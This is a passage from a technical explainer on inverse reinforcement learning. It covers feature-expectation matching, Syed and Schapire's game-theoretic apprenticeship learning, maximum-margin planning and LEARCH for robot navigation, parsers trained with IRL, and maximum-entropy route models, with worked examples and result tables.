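Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain how the method extends to continuous states, where it is impossible to list every inequality. The learner assumes a linear reward, checks the inequalities at sampled states, and penalises violations instead of forbidding them, because there may be no weights that make the demonstrator exactly optimal. Ng and Russell's third algorithm, for recorded trajectories, repeatedly looks for weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far, then adds the best policy for those weights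 to the policies being compared. The slides describe it as an important first step but not very practical.

### Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng developed this kind of loop into an algorithm with a performance guarantee. Their projection version works as follows:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations.
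2. Choose any starting policy and let $\bar\mu$ be its feature expectations.
3. Set the weights to $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. This rewards features that the demonstrator accumulates more of than the learner and penalises those they accumulate less of.
4. Solve the forward problem for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, and compute the feature expectations $\mu'$ of the resulting policy.
5. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu'$:

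$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \frac{(\mu' - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{\|\mu' - \bar\mu\|^2}\,(\mu' - \bar\mu)$$

6. Stop if $\bar\mu$ is within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$. Otherwise return to step 3.

The final $\bar\mu$ is a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies the algorithm found. At the start of each run, the learner picks one of these policies at random, using the weights as probabilities.

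Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example mistakenly switches between A and B at every step. The features record which state the agent is in. Starting from A, the demonstrator's discounted totals are 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A learner that begins with "always stay" has totals of 2 and 0, so its first weights are −2/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The best policy for those weights moves to B and stays there, with totals of 1 and 1. The demonstrator's totals lie on the line between the two policies' totals, so the nearest point on that line matches them exactly and the algorithm stops.

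It returns a mixed policy that stays in A forever with probability 1/3 and moves to B permanently with probability 2/3. This policy earns 2/3 under the true reward, the same as the demonstrator, even though it never alternates. Both do poorly compared with the best policy, which earns 1.

The weights need not approximate the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares them to a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far. As the learner's feature counts approach the demonstrator's, $\mu_E - \bar\mu$ shrinks towards zero, so the last weights mostly reflect the remaining mismatch.

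### Why the algorithm works, and what it needs

Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights $w^*$ add up to at most 1, and that every feature lies between 0 and 1. If the mixed policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|V(\tilde\pi) - V(\pi_E)| = |w^* \cdot (\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w^*\|_2\, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

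It remains to show that the loop gets this close. Let $t$ be the current distance between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu_E$. The new policy is optimal for the weights $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, so under those weights it does at least as well as the demonstrator. Its point must therefore lie at least as far as $\mu_E$ in the direction from $\bar\mu$ to $\mu_E$, and the line towards it passes closer to $\mu_E$ than $\bar\mu$ does. No two points are more than $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$ apart, which limits how far the line can veer away, and the geometry gives

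$$t_{\text{new}}^2 \le t^2\left(1 - \frac{(1-\gamma)^2 t^2}{k}\right)$$

While the distance exceeds $\epsilon$, each round shrinks it by at least a fixed proportion. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds is

$$n = O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

The learner also has to estimate $\mu_E$ from data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to fall from the true mean. Applying it to each of the $k$ features shows that, for a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

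$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Neither bound depends directly on the number of states, although the cost of each forward problem does.

The second formula still gives about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, an allowed loss of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure. Later work derived tighter bounds.

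### Gridworld, highway and parking lot

Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiments needed far less data than that. Their 128 by 128 grid was divided into 64 square blocks, with one feature per block and positive rewards in only a few. Actions failed 30% of the time and moved the agent at random instead. The learner knew the dynamics, observed an optimal demonstrator, and approached the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories.

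They compared IRL with three simpler methods. The first copied the demonstrator's action in cells the demonstrator had visited and chose at random elsewhere, and it needed far more demonstrations than IRL. The other two used a single rule for each block, either taking the demonstrator's most common action there or choosing actions at random with the demonstrator's frequencies. Neither matched the demonstrator's performance, because the best action varies within a block. IRL did better because 64 weights, together with the known dynamics, determine what to do in all 16,384 cells, including those the demonstrator never visited. It needed even fewer demonstrations when the learner also knew which blocks had rewards.

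The second experiment used a simulated highway. The car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic, and could use any of three lanes or the grass on either side. The features were the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the experimenters looked through the resulting policies and chose one for each style. The figures for collisions and the right lane are percentages of driving time.

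| Style | Collisions: driver | Collisions: learner | Right lane: driver | Right lane: learner | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 60.4 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 | 13.3 | 47.0 | 57.6 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 | −0.106 |
| Right-hand grass, returning to hit cars | 6.0 | 5.7 | 29.1 | 26.7 | 0.108 |
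| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.009 |

The learned policies reproduced each style recognisably, and the signs of the collision weights make sense. The weights are less reliable as a description of what the driver wanted. In the first style, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but the learned weights for the two lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The experiment had no true reward to compare the weights with. Because people chose the policies by eye, it doesn't test whether the algorithm could have selected a good one on its own.

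Abbeel, Dolgov, Ng and Thrun applied the same idea to a real robotic car in *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* (2008). The car's planner minimised a weighted sum of costs. The learner inferred the weights from a few demonstrated trajectories and could reproduce different styles of driving through the lot. The setting suited the method because a working planner could already solve the forward problem and its designers had already listed the relevant costs, so only the weights had to be learned.

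### Outperforming the demonstrator

Matching feature expectations ties the learner to the demonstrator's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. After reversing the sign of the bad ones, all the true weights are non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. The learner then chooses a mixed policy $\psi$ to maximise its advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

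$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\, \min_{w}\; \big[w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\big]$$

This is a zero-sum game in which an opponent chooses the weights. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the demonstrator. The value $v^*$ is therefore positive exactly when some mixed policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. It is never negative, because the best policy for any given weights does at least as well as the demonstrator.

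How far the learner can beat the alternating demonstrator depends on the choice of features. If both "in A" and "in B" might be good, spending more time in B means spending less in A, so no policy improves on both totals and $v^* = 0$. If the designer knows that only time in B counts, the learner moves to B and stays there, beating the demonstrator by 1/3.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it solves the forward problem for the current weights, then shifts weight towards features on which the new policy does poorly relative to the demonstrator. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$ instead of $k \log k$. Given enough demonstrations, the mixture's value is at least $V(\pi_E) + v^* - \epsilon$ with high probability.

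They tested it on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while the game algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit cars and often left the road. From this demonstrator, the game algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. It did the same with no demonstrator at all, so in that case the good driving must have come from the signs of the features. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes $v^*$ zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitation.

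### One linear programme instead of a loop

Both algorithms solve a new forward problem in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replace the loop with a single linear programme. Its main variables are the occupancies $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. With $\alpha(s)$ as the probability of starting in $s$, the programme maximises $B$ subject to

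$$B \le \sum_{s,a} \phi_i(s,a)\,x(s,a) - \mu_{E,i} \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

The first condition makes $B$ the learner's smallest advantage on any feature, so the maximum of $B$ is $v^*$. The second requires the visits to each state to equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from state transitions. Any occupancies that satisfy the second condition are produced by a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$.

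This formula also turns a mixed policy into an ordinary one. The mixture that matched the alternating demonstrator has an occupancy of 2/3 for each of staying in A, switching in A and staying in B. So the equivalent ordinary policy stays or switches with equal probability at every step in A, and always stays in B.

Syed and colleagues measured how many seconds each method took to reach 95% of an optimal demonstrator's value on gridworlds, averaged over ten trials. They gave the methods the exact feature expectations, so the results show how much computation each method needs, not how much data.

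| Grid | Features | Game algorithm, value iteration | Game algorithm, policy iteration | Single linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 9 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 406 | 308 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 589 |

The linear programme was most advantageous when there were many features. Abbeel and Ng had suggested working with visit rates in this way in 2004, but they expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems. In 2008, a desktop computer solved a problem with 65,536 states in under ten minutes.

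The linear programme ran faster than the game algorithm but learned worse policies when the demonstrator was poor. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used three demonstrators, each the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored the learned policies under 10,000 random weightings of the features. With the fast demonstrator, which averaged 8.25, the game algorithm scored 9.83 and the linear programme 8.84. The ordering was the same with the other two demonstrators.

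No policy could beat these demonstrators on all three features, so $v^*$ was zero. Any policy that did at least as well as the demonstrators on every feature therefore solved the linear programme, even if it missed easy improvements on two of the features. The game algorithm has the same formal guarantee, but it probably made those improvements because it trained against weights spread over several features.

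### The choice of features

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the features. If the best linear reward differs from the true one by up to $\eta$ in some state, a learner that matches the feature expectations can still earn a return $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ lower than the demonstrator's. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.05 per step allows a loss of 10, out of a largest possible return of 100. The learner may also behave in ways the demonstrator never would. If no feature measures how closely a car passes cyclists, for example, a policy can match every feature expectation while passing them dangerously.

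Adding features reduces this error but weakens generalisation. Abbeel and Ng note that one feature for every state-action pair can represent any reward. The feature expectations are then the occupancies, so matching them means taking each action in each state as often as the demonstrator did. The bound on the number of demonstrations also grows slightly faster than the number of features. The gridworld learner needed so few demonstrations because the experimenters had drawn the blocks to fit the reward.

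Abbeel and Ng left nonlinear rewards and automatic feature construction as open problems. Levine, Popović and Koltun took up both in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011). A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, so states with similar features receive similar rewards. As a poster by Popović and his co-authors shows, the method estimates rewards at a limited set of points in feature space and interpolates between them. It also learns how much each feature should count towards similarity, so it can ignore irrelevant ones.

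This can represent a driver who minds high speed only near a school, without a separate feature for "speed near a school". It also works with demonstrators who sometimes choose worse actions. But matching the totals of the original features no longer guarantees matching the demonstrator's value, because the reward is no longer a weighted sum of them. The designer must still supply the measurements used to build the reward, and the learned reward cannot account for cyclists if none of those measurements includes their positions.

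## Maximum-margin planning and structured prediction

A robot driving across country needs a single route, often over ground where nobody has demonstrated anything. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead returns a random mixture of policies for the environment in which it observed the demonstrator. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, start from several maps, each with its own start, goal and demonstrated route. Their learner looks for one cost function under which an ordinary route planner would choose the demonstrated routes, then applies that function to new maps. (A cost is a negative reward, so the planner minimises the total.)

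Maximum-margin planning treats inverse reinforcement learning as structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts outputs with many interdependent parts, such as a path, the parse tree of a sentence or a sequence of labels. A structured predictor scores whole outputs and searches for the best one. In route planning, the output is a path, its score is its total cost, and the planner finds the path with the lowest cost.

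Predicting a route one part at a time works badly. A classifier that decides separately whether the route crosses each square will probably return scattered squares that don't join up. Ratliff and colleagues tried a classifier that predicted the next move from the current square. It was typically right 70% to 85% of the time, but the resulting paths matched the demonstrations poorly. Even at 85% accuracy, the chance of getting 20 moves in a row right is only about 4% if the errors are independent.

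### The margin constraint

Let $F_i$ be the matrix of features for map $i$, with one column for each state-action pair, and let $\mu_i$ count how often the demonstrated route uses each pair. The route's feature totals are then $F_i\mu_i$, and its cost under weights $w$ is $w^\top F_i \mu_i$. Requiring only that no other route be cheaper would allow the zero weights, as in Ng and Russell's inequalities. Maximum Margin Planning (MMP) requires a gap:

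$$w^\top F_i \mu_i \;\le\; w^\top F_i \mu - l_i^\top \mu \qquad \text{for every route } \mu$$

The loss vector $l_i$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. In the simplest version, this number is 0 on the demonstrated route and 1 elsewhere, so $l_i^\top\mu$ counts the steps that a route takes away from the demonstration. A route that strays for one square needs to score only slightly worse than the demonstrated one, but a completely different route must score much worse. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a loss that rises gradually with distance from the demonstrated route. Because large weights would turn any small advantage into a large gap, the learner also looks for the smallest weights that meet these requirements.

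The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the size of the map, but the learner needs to check only the one that minimises the right-hand side. Finding it is an ordinary planning problem with altered costs, $w^\top F_i - l_i^\top$. Subtracting the loss lowers the cost of squares off the demonstrated route, so the planner returns the strongest alternative to the demonstration.

Usually no weights satisfy every constraint, so MMP minimises the average violation plus a penalty on large weights:

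$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w^\top F_i\mu_i - \min_{\mu}\,(w^\top F_i - l_i^\top)\mu\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The term in brackets is the slack for example $i$. It is never negative, because the demonstrated route is one of the candidates and has no loss. It is also at least as large as the loss of the route the planner would choose under the unaltered costs, since that route costs no more than the demonstrated one. Small slack therefore guarantees that the planner's routes on the training maps stay close to the demonstrations.

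The objective is convex but has kinks where the planner switches from one route to another. The subgradient method handles these by following the slope for whichever route the planner currently returns, $\mu_i^*$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(\mu_i - \mu_i^*) + \lambda w\right)$$

Apart from the $\lambda w$ term, the update is the difference in feature totals between the demonstrated routes and the planner's. A feature's cost falls if it is more common on the demonstrated routes and rises if it is more common on the planner's.

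### Updates on a small grid

Suppose a grid is two squares high and five wide, with the start and goal in the bottom corners. The three squares between them are grass, and the five in the top row are road. A fence between the rows, open only at the two ends, leaves two routes. The demonstrator takes the road.

The features count road and grass squares, so the demonstrated road route has totals of (5, 0) and the shortcut has (0, 3). Each grass square has a loss of 1, so the shortcut must cost at least 3 more than the road route. Both kinds of square start with a cost of 2, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. This example ignores the penalty on large weights. The road route costs 10 and the shortcut costs 6, or 3 after subtracting the loss, so the planner returns the shortcut. The feature totals differ by (5, −3), so the update lowers the cost of road by 0.5, to 1.5, and raises the cost of grass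 by 0.3, to 2.3.

| Updates | Cost of a road square | Cost of a grass square | Road route | Shortcut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 6.2 |

After two updates the planner would already take the road, but the gap of 2.8 is just short of the margin, so the learner makes a third update before it stops.

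Doubling both costs in the last row would not change the route. Adding 4 to both would make the planner choose the grass again, at 20.7 against 22.5, because the road route has two more squares. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy in a process that never ends, but here an equal addition to every cost penalises longer routes. Demonstrations between a fixed start and goal therefore give some information about the constant, although many pairs of costs would still explain this demonstration.

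### Why a fast planner makes this practical

Ratliff and colleagues also wrote the problem as a single quadratic programme, with a value for each state and a constraint for each state-action pair. A map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares with eight moves from each square gives about eight million constraints per example. The subgradient method only has to run the planner once per example in each round, and it can use any planner that finds the optimal route.

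When moves are deterministic, A* is usually a good choice. It searches outward from the start, first exploring the squares with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the cost remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns the lowest-cost route, often without searching most of the map. A* needs positive costs, since each trip around a loop with negative cost would lower the route's total cost. The learner therefore adjusts the weights after each update to keep all the costs positive.

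Ratliff and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a learner that receives planning problems one at a time and sees the correct route after each. If some fixed weights satisfy every margin, the learner's total loss grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of problems, so its average loss shrinks. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the maps, but it gets worse if the weights needed are large.

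In their first experiment, the planner learned to follow roads in one part of a satellite image from a single route drawn on another part. When trained on a different route, it learned to hide among trees. A second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter. The costs learned by MMP led to better routes than a regression trained on regions a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost, even though that person had already seen MMP's cost maps.

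### Nonlinear costs

A linear cost still depends on someone choosing good features. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, replaces it with a cost learned by LEARCH, a family of algorithms that can use almost any regression method. In each round, the planner finds the lowest-cost route under the loss-altered costs. LEARCH labels the feature vectors along that route +1 and those along the demonstrated route −1, then fits a regression to the labels. It adds a small multiple of the fitted function to the logarithm of the cost.

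Working with the logarithm keeps every cost positive without a separate correction and lets costs vary over a much wider range. In the grid example, suppose the regression returns exactly +1 for grass and −1 for road. A step of 0.5 multiplies the cost of grass by 1.65 and divides the cost of road by the same factor. The road route then costs 6.1 and the shortcut 9.9, so one update is enough to satisfy the margin.

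Ratliff and colleagues compared linear costs with exponentials of linear functions on satellite imagery, using only blurred versions of a greyscale image as features. The best linear cost varied so little that the planner took nearly the shortest path. The exponential cost reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour on unseen terrain after six rounds. In their navigation work, fully nonlinear regressions often fitted the training routes more closely than simpler ones but did worse on validation routes. A mostly linear function with a few features learned by regression trees worked best overall.

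### Demonstrations that no cost can explain

People rarely act optimally, and sometimes no cost function of the chosen form makes their route optimal. Suppose someone walks a wide arc around a tree on a uniform lawn. Every square of grass has the same features and therefore the same cost, so a tighter arc always has a lower total cost. Ratliff and colleagues report that a high percentage of human examples have this problem to a small degree, and that the routes are often a few percent longer than necessary.

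MMP doesn't require a perfect fit. Slack lets the learner violate a constraint for a penalty, so the problem always has a solution. But the violated constraint still affects the weights. If the demonstrated arc covers 12 squares of grass and the planner's covers 10, every update lowers the cost of grass, and no update removes the discrepancy. Ratliff and colleagues show a case in which one such example lowers the cost of grass so much that the planner no longer reproduces a second route, which it could have matched perfectly.

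Their first remedy is to normalise each route's feature counts before comparing them. The lawn example then has no effect, because both routes are all grass. They prove that the normalised update still points broadly in the original direction unless the two sets of counts are proportional.

The second remedy treats the demonstration as approximate. The learner draws a corridor around the demonstrated route and compares the planner's route with the lowest-cost route inside the corridor, so a small wobble near an obstacle isn't treated as a preference for obstacles. This makes the objective non-convex, so the learner could in principle settle on a poor cost function, but Ratliff and colleagues found the solutions satisfactory whenever they used more than a few examples. Both changes improved performance on validation routes, provided the corridor wasn't too wide.

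Neither remedy distinguishes a mistake from a missing feature. The person on the lawn may have walked carelessly, or may have known that the ground under the tree was soft. If softness is not among the features, both explanations produce the same slack, and the normalised update accounts for neither. MMP is more useful for imitation than for learning what someone values. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich likewise aim to mimic the output and do not claim that the demonstrator has a reward function. Maximum-entropy models address part of the problem by assigning probabilities to imperfect routes.

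### Crusher and LittleDog

The largest test of these methods used Crusher, a six-wheeled robot designed for rough terrain. Its planner needed a cost for every patch of ground. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* that Crusher could drive through bushes and across ditches, so the costs had to reflect how much vegetation was worth crossing to avoid a small ditch, not just which ground was passable. Tuning these costs by hand took someone who understood both the perception software and the planner, and who had to revisit the work whenever the perception software changed. With demonstrations, engineers can reprocess the same examples and learn the costs again.

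For long routes, Crusher used a cost map prepared in advance from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Producing one by hand usually took several days per site. With LEARCH, a person instead drew example routes on the imagery. This setting is close to fully observable because the person drew the routes while looking at the data the learner used to compute its features.

Ratliff and colleagues compared a learned map with an existing hand-tuned one for a site of about 60 square kilometres, divided into roughly 167 million squares, each 60 centimetres wide. A team member who had not worked on the overhead maps drew the validation routes. The loss measured how far the planned routes strayed from these, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.675 for the hand-tuned map and 0.551 for the learned one, an 18% improvement, but routes planned with the learned map still often differed from the person's.

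They also drove Crusher over two courses, changing only the overhead map. They scored the runs using costs from the robot's own sensors, which measured the ground in far more detail than the map.

| Course | Overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
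| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. Two courses are a small sample, and the scoring costs came from years of engineering, so they measure risk as Crusher's engineers understood it. The wider driving record suggests that the maps were reliable. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported over 150 kilometres of autonomous driving, and the distance driven with LEARCH maps in monitored tests later passed 600 kilometres.

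Overhead maps are an easy case because the whole map is available before the robot sets off. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) extended the approach to onboard sensors, which provide incomplete terrain data that changes as the robot moves.

Ratliff and colleagues also used LEARCH to choose footsteps for LittleDog, a four-legged robot. They steered the robot by remote control over rough ground and recorded where it placed its feet. For each step, the learner considered 961 possible positions. The features described the shape of the ground, how far the robot would have to stretch and how stable it would be afterwards. The cost function was an ensemble of small neural networks. With so few candidates, the planner could evaluate every one, but it planned only the next step.

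On new terrain, the learned costs were lower at cracks in the rock like those the operator had used as footholds. On flat ground, they still reflected the limits of the robot's legs. Ratliff and colleagues illustrate these results with pictures and give no error rate or comparison with hand-tuned costs, so the evidence is much weaker than for Crusher.

### Parsing as a planning problem

If planning is a kind of structured prediction, IRL algorithms should also be able to train structured predictors outside robotics. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) tested this on parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure.

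Their parser uses a grammar whose rules split a phrase into smaller phrases or replace it with a word. For example, a verb phrase might split into a verb and a noun phrase. The state is a partly built parse tree. An action chooses an unexpanded phrase, a rule to apply and the point at which to divide the words. Taking the same action on the same tree always gives the same larger tree. Each rule's score serves as the reward, and the best parse has the highest total. The demonstrations are trees that linguists drew by hand.

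The trees don't record the order in which the linguists applied the rules, so Neu and Szepesvári always expand the leftmost phrase first. This doesn't affect the total score. The forward problem is to find the best parse, and dynamic programming can solve it in time proportional to the cube of the sentence's length because the best structure for one stretch of words doesn't depend on the rest of the tree.

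The rule scores themselves are not identifiable. Suppose we add 1 point to the score of every rule that expands a noun phrase and subtract 1 point for each noun phrase a rule creates. In a complete parse, every noun phrase that one rule creates is expanded by another, so the changes cancel. This is potential shaping, and it doesn't affect which parse the parser chooses, even on new text.

Neu and Szepesvári compared six parser-training methods derived from IRL and showed that several are variations on MMP. Removing the loss and the penalty on weights gives the perceptron, which parsing researchers already used. Making its updates multiplicative gives Syed and Schapire's game algorithm, and a particular choice of step sizes and penalty gives Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Maximum-entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole parses, and policy matching adjusts the scores so that the parser's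 choice probabilities at each step match the linguists' choices.

The data were sentences of up to 15 words from the Wall Street Journal section of the Penn Treebank, and the methods learned 3,392 rule scores. The baseline set each score from how often the rule appears in the treebank. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the percentage of predicted phrases that are correct with the percentage of correct phrases that the parser finds. The first column uses the standard test section, and the second gives the average over ten splits of the data.

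| Method | Standard test section | Average of ten splits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule frequencies (baseline) | 84.47 | 86.12 |
| Projection algorithm | 76.81 | not reported |
| Game algorithm | 86.54 | 87.84 |
| Perceptron | 86.69 | 87.86 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 87.26 | 88.28 |
| MMP | 87.86 | 88.45 |
| Policy matching | 88.03 | 88.26 |

The last three methods did significantly better than the perceptron and the game algorithm, but did not differ significantly from one another. With a penalty on large weights, policy matching reached 88.58 on the standard section and removed 26% of the baseline's errors, against 21% for maximum-entropy IRL, but this apparent advantage was not statistically significant over the ten splits. Neu and Szepesvári conclude that the usual practice of testing on one section can be misleading.

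The projection algorithm probably failed partly because its guarantee applies to a random mixture of policies, whereas the parser used a single set of weights so that it would always give the same answer.

MMP's advantage over the baseline also depended on the amount of training data. It removed about 6% of the baseline's errors when trained on one section of the treebank and about 22% when trained on twenty. Neu and Szepesvári chose a simple grammar to make a thorough comparison feasible, and the comparison still took about 30,000 hours of computing. Better parsers existed at the time, and they cite one with richer features that scored 90.9 on the same task.

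### Language generation

Writing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time has the same form as parsing. The state is the text so far, including any prompt, and the action is the next token. Each action adds a token to the end of the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. A document written by a person records every state and action, so the text is fully observable in this sense, although the facts and intentions that guided the writer are not part of it.

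The forward problem is much harder in text generation than in parsing. A parser can solve a stretch of words once and reuse the answer, but the best continuation of a text may depend on everything before it, and two different texts never lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. MMP requires finding the strongest competitor to a demonstration, which can then be done only approximately, even with known dynamics and a perfect record.

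Identification has a simple answer here. Consider a soft-optimal writer with temperature $\lambda$ and no discounting, and let $R(x,y)$ be the total reward for writing the complete response $y$ to the prompt $x$. For any two responses,

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} = R(x,y) - R(x,y')$$

The writer's behaviour reveals how much better one complete response is than another to the same prompt, but not how the reward is divided among the tokens or how responses to different prompts compare. For example, a reward of 3 on the last token of a three-token response and a reward of 1 on each token can describe the same preferences, provided the totals for all other responses stay the same. In practice, a dataset often has only one response per prompt, so a learner has to estimate even the differences between responses to the same prompt by generalising from similar prompts.

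The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is to maximise the probability of each recorded token given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence result implies that the standard form of IRL over the same set of models would return the same model. To do better, an IRL method for language could make the reward depend on only a few properties of the finished text, or use information that the demonstrations don't contain.

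## Maximum-entropy models and route choice

Maximum Margin Planning looks for costs that make the demonstrated route better than every other. But drivers travelling between the same two places often take different routes, and no costs can make each route the single best. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead gives every route a probability. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's condition that the learner's expected feature totals should match the demonstrator's.

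Matching the average feature totals of the recorded trips does not determine the probability of each route. Suppose three roads take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and the recorded trips average 11 minutes. Everyone might take the middle road, half the drivers might take the fastest and half the slowest, or a third might take each. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is a route. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across routes, so here they would give each road a probability of one third. Any other choice would favour some roads without evidence from the feature totals.

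### From feature matching to route probabilities

Assume for now that every turn leads to a known road. Let $f(\zeta)$ be the feature totals along route $\zeta$, and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise the entropy subject to

$$\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f(\zeta) = \tilde f, \qquad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$$

The standard method for constrained problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call the multipliers $w$ for the features and $\nu$ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

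$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + w \cdot f(\zeta) + \nu = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{w \cdot f(\zeta')}$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by $e$, about 2.7.

The weights that satisfy the matching constraint are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstration is $w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

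$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f(\zeta)$$

The gradient of the average log-probability is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected totals under the model. Maximum Margin Planning has nearly the same update, but it subtracts the totals of the single strongest competing route instead of an average over all routes. The gradient is zero only when the totals match, so, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, the fitted model achieves the same expected reward as the demonstrators under any reward linear in the features. The average log-probability is concave in $w$, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum.

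Suppose travel time is the only feature, and 88% of drivers take a 10-minute road while 12% take a 12-minute one. In the model, the ratio of the first probability to the second is $e^{-2w}$, and the observed ratio is 0.88/0.12 = 7.3. The logarithm of 7.3 is 1.99, so $w$ is about −1, and each extra minute lowers the reward by about 1.

Gradient steps reach the same answer. At $w = -0.5$, the model predicts that 73% of drivers take the faster road, for an average of 10.54 minutes. The recorded average is 10.24 minutes, so the gradient is 10.24 − 10.54 = −0.30 and the next step lowers $w$. At $w = -1$, the predicted average is also 10.24 minutes, so the gradient is zero.

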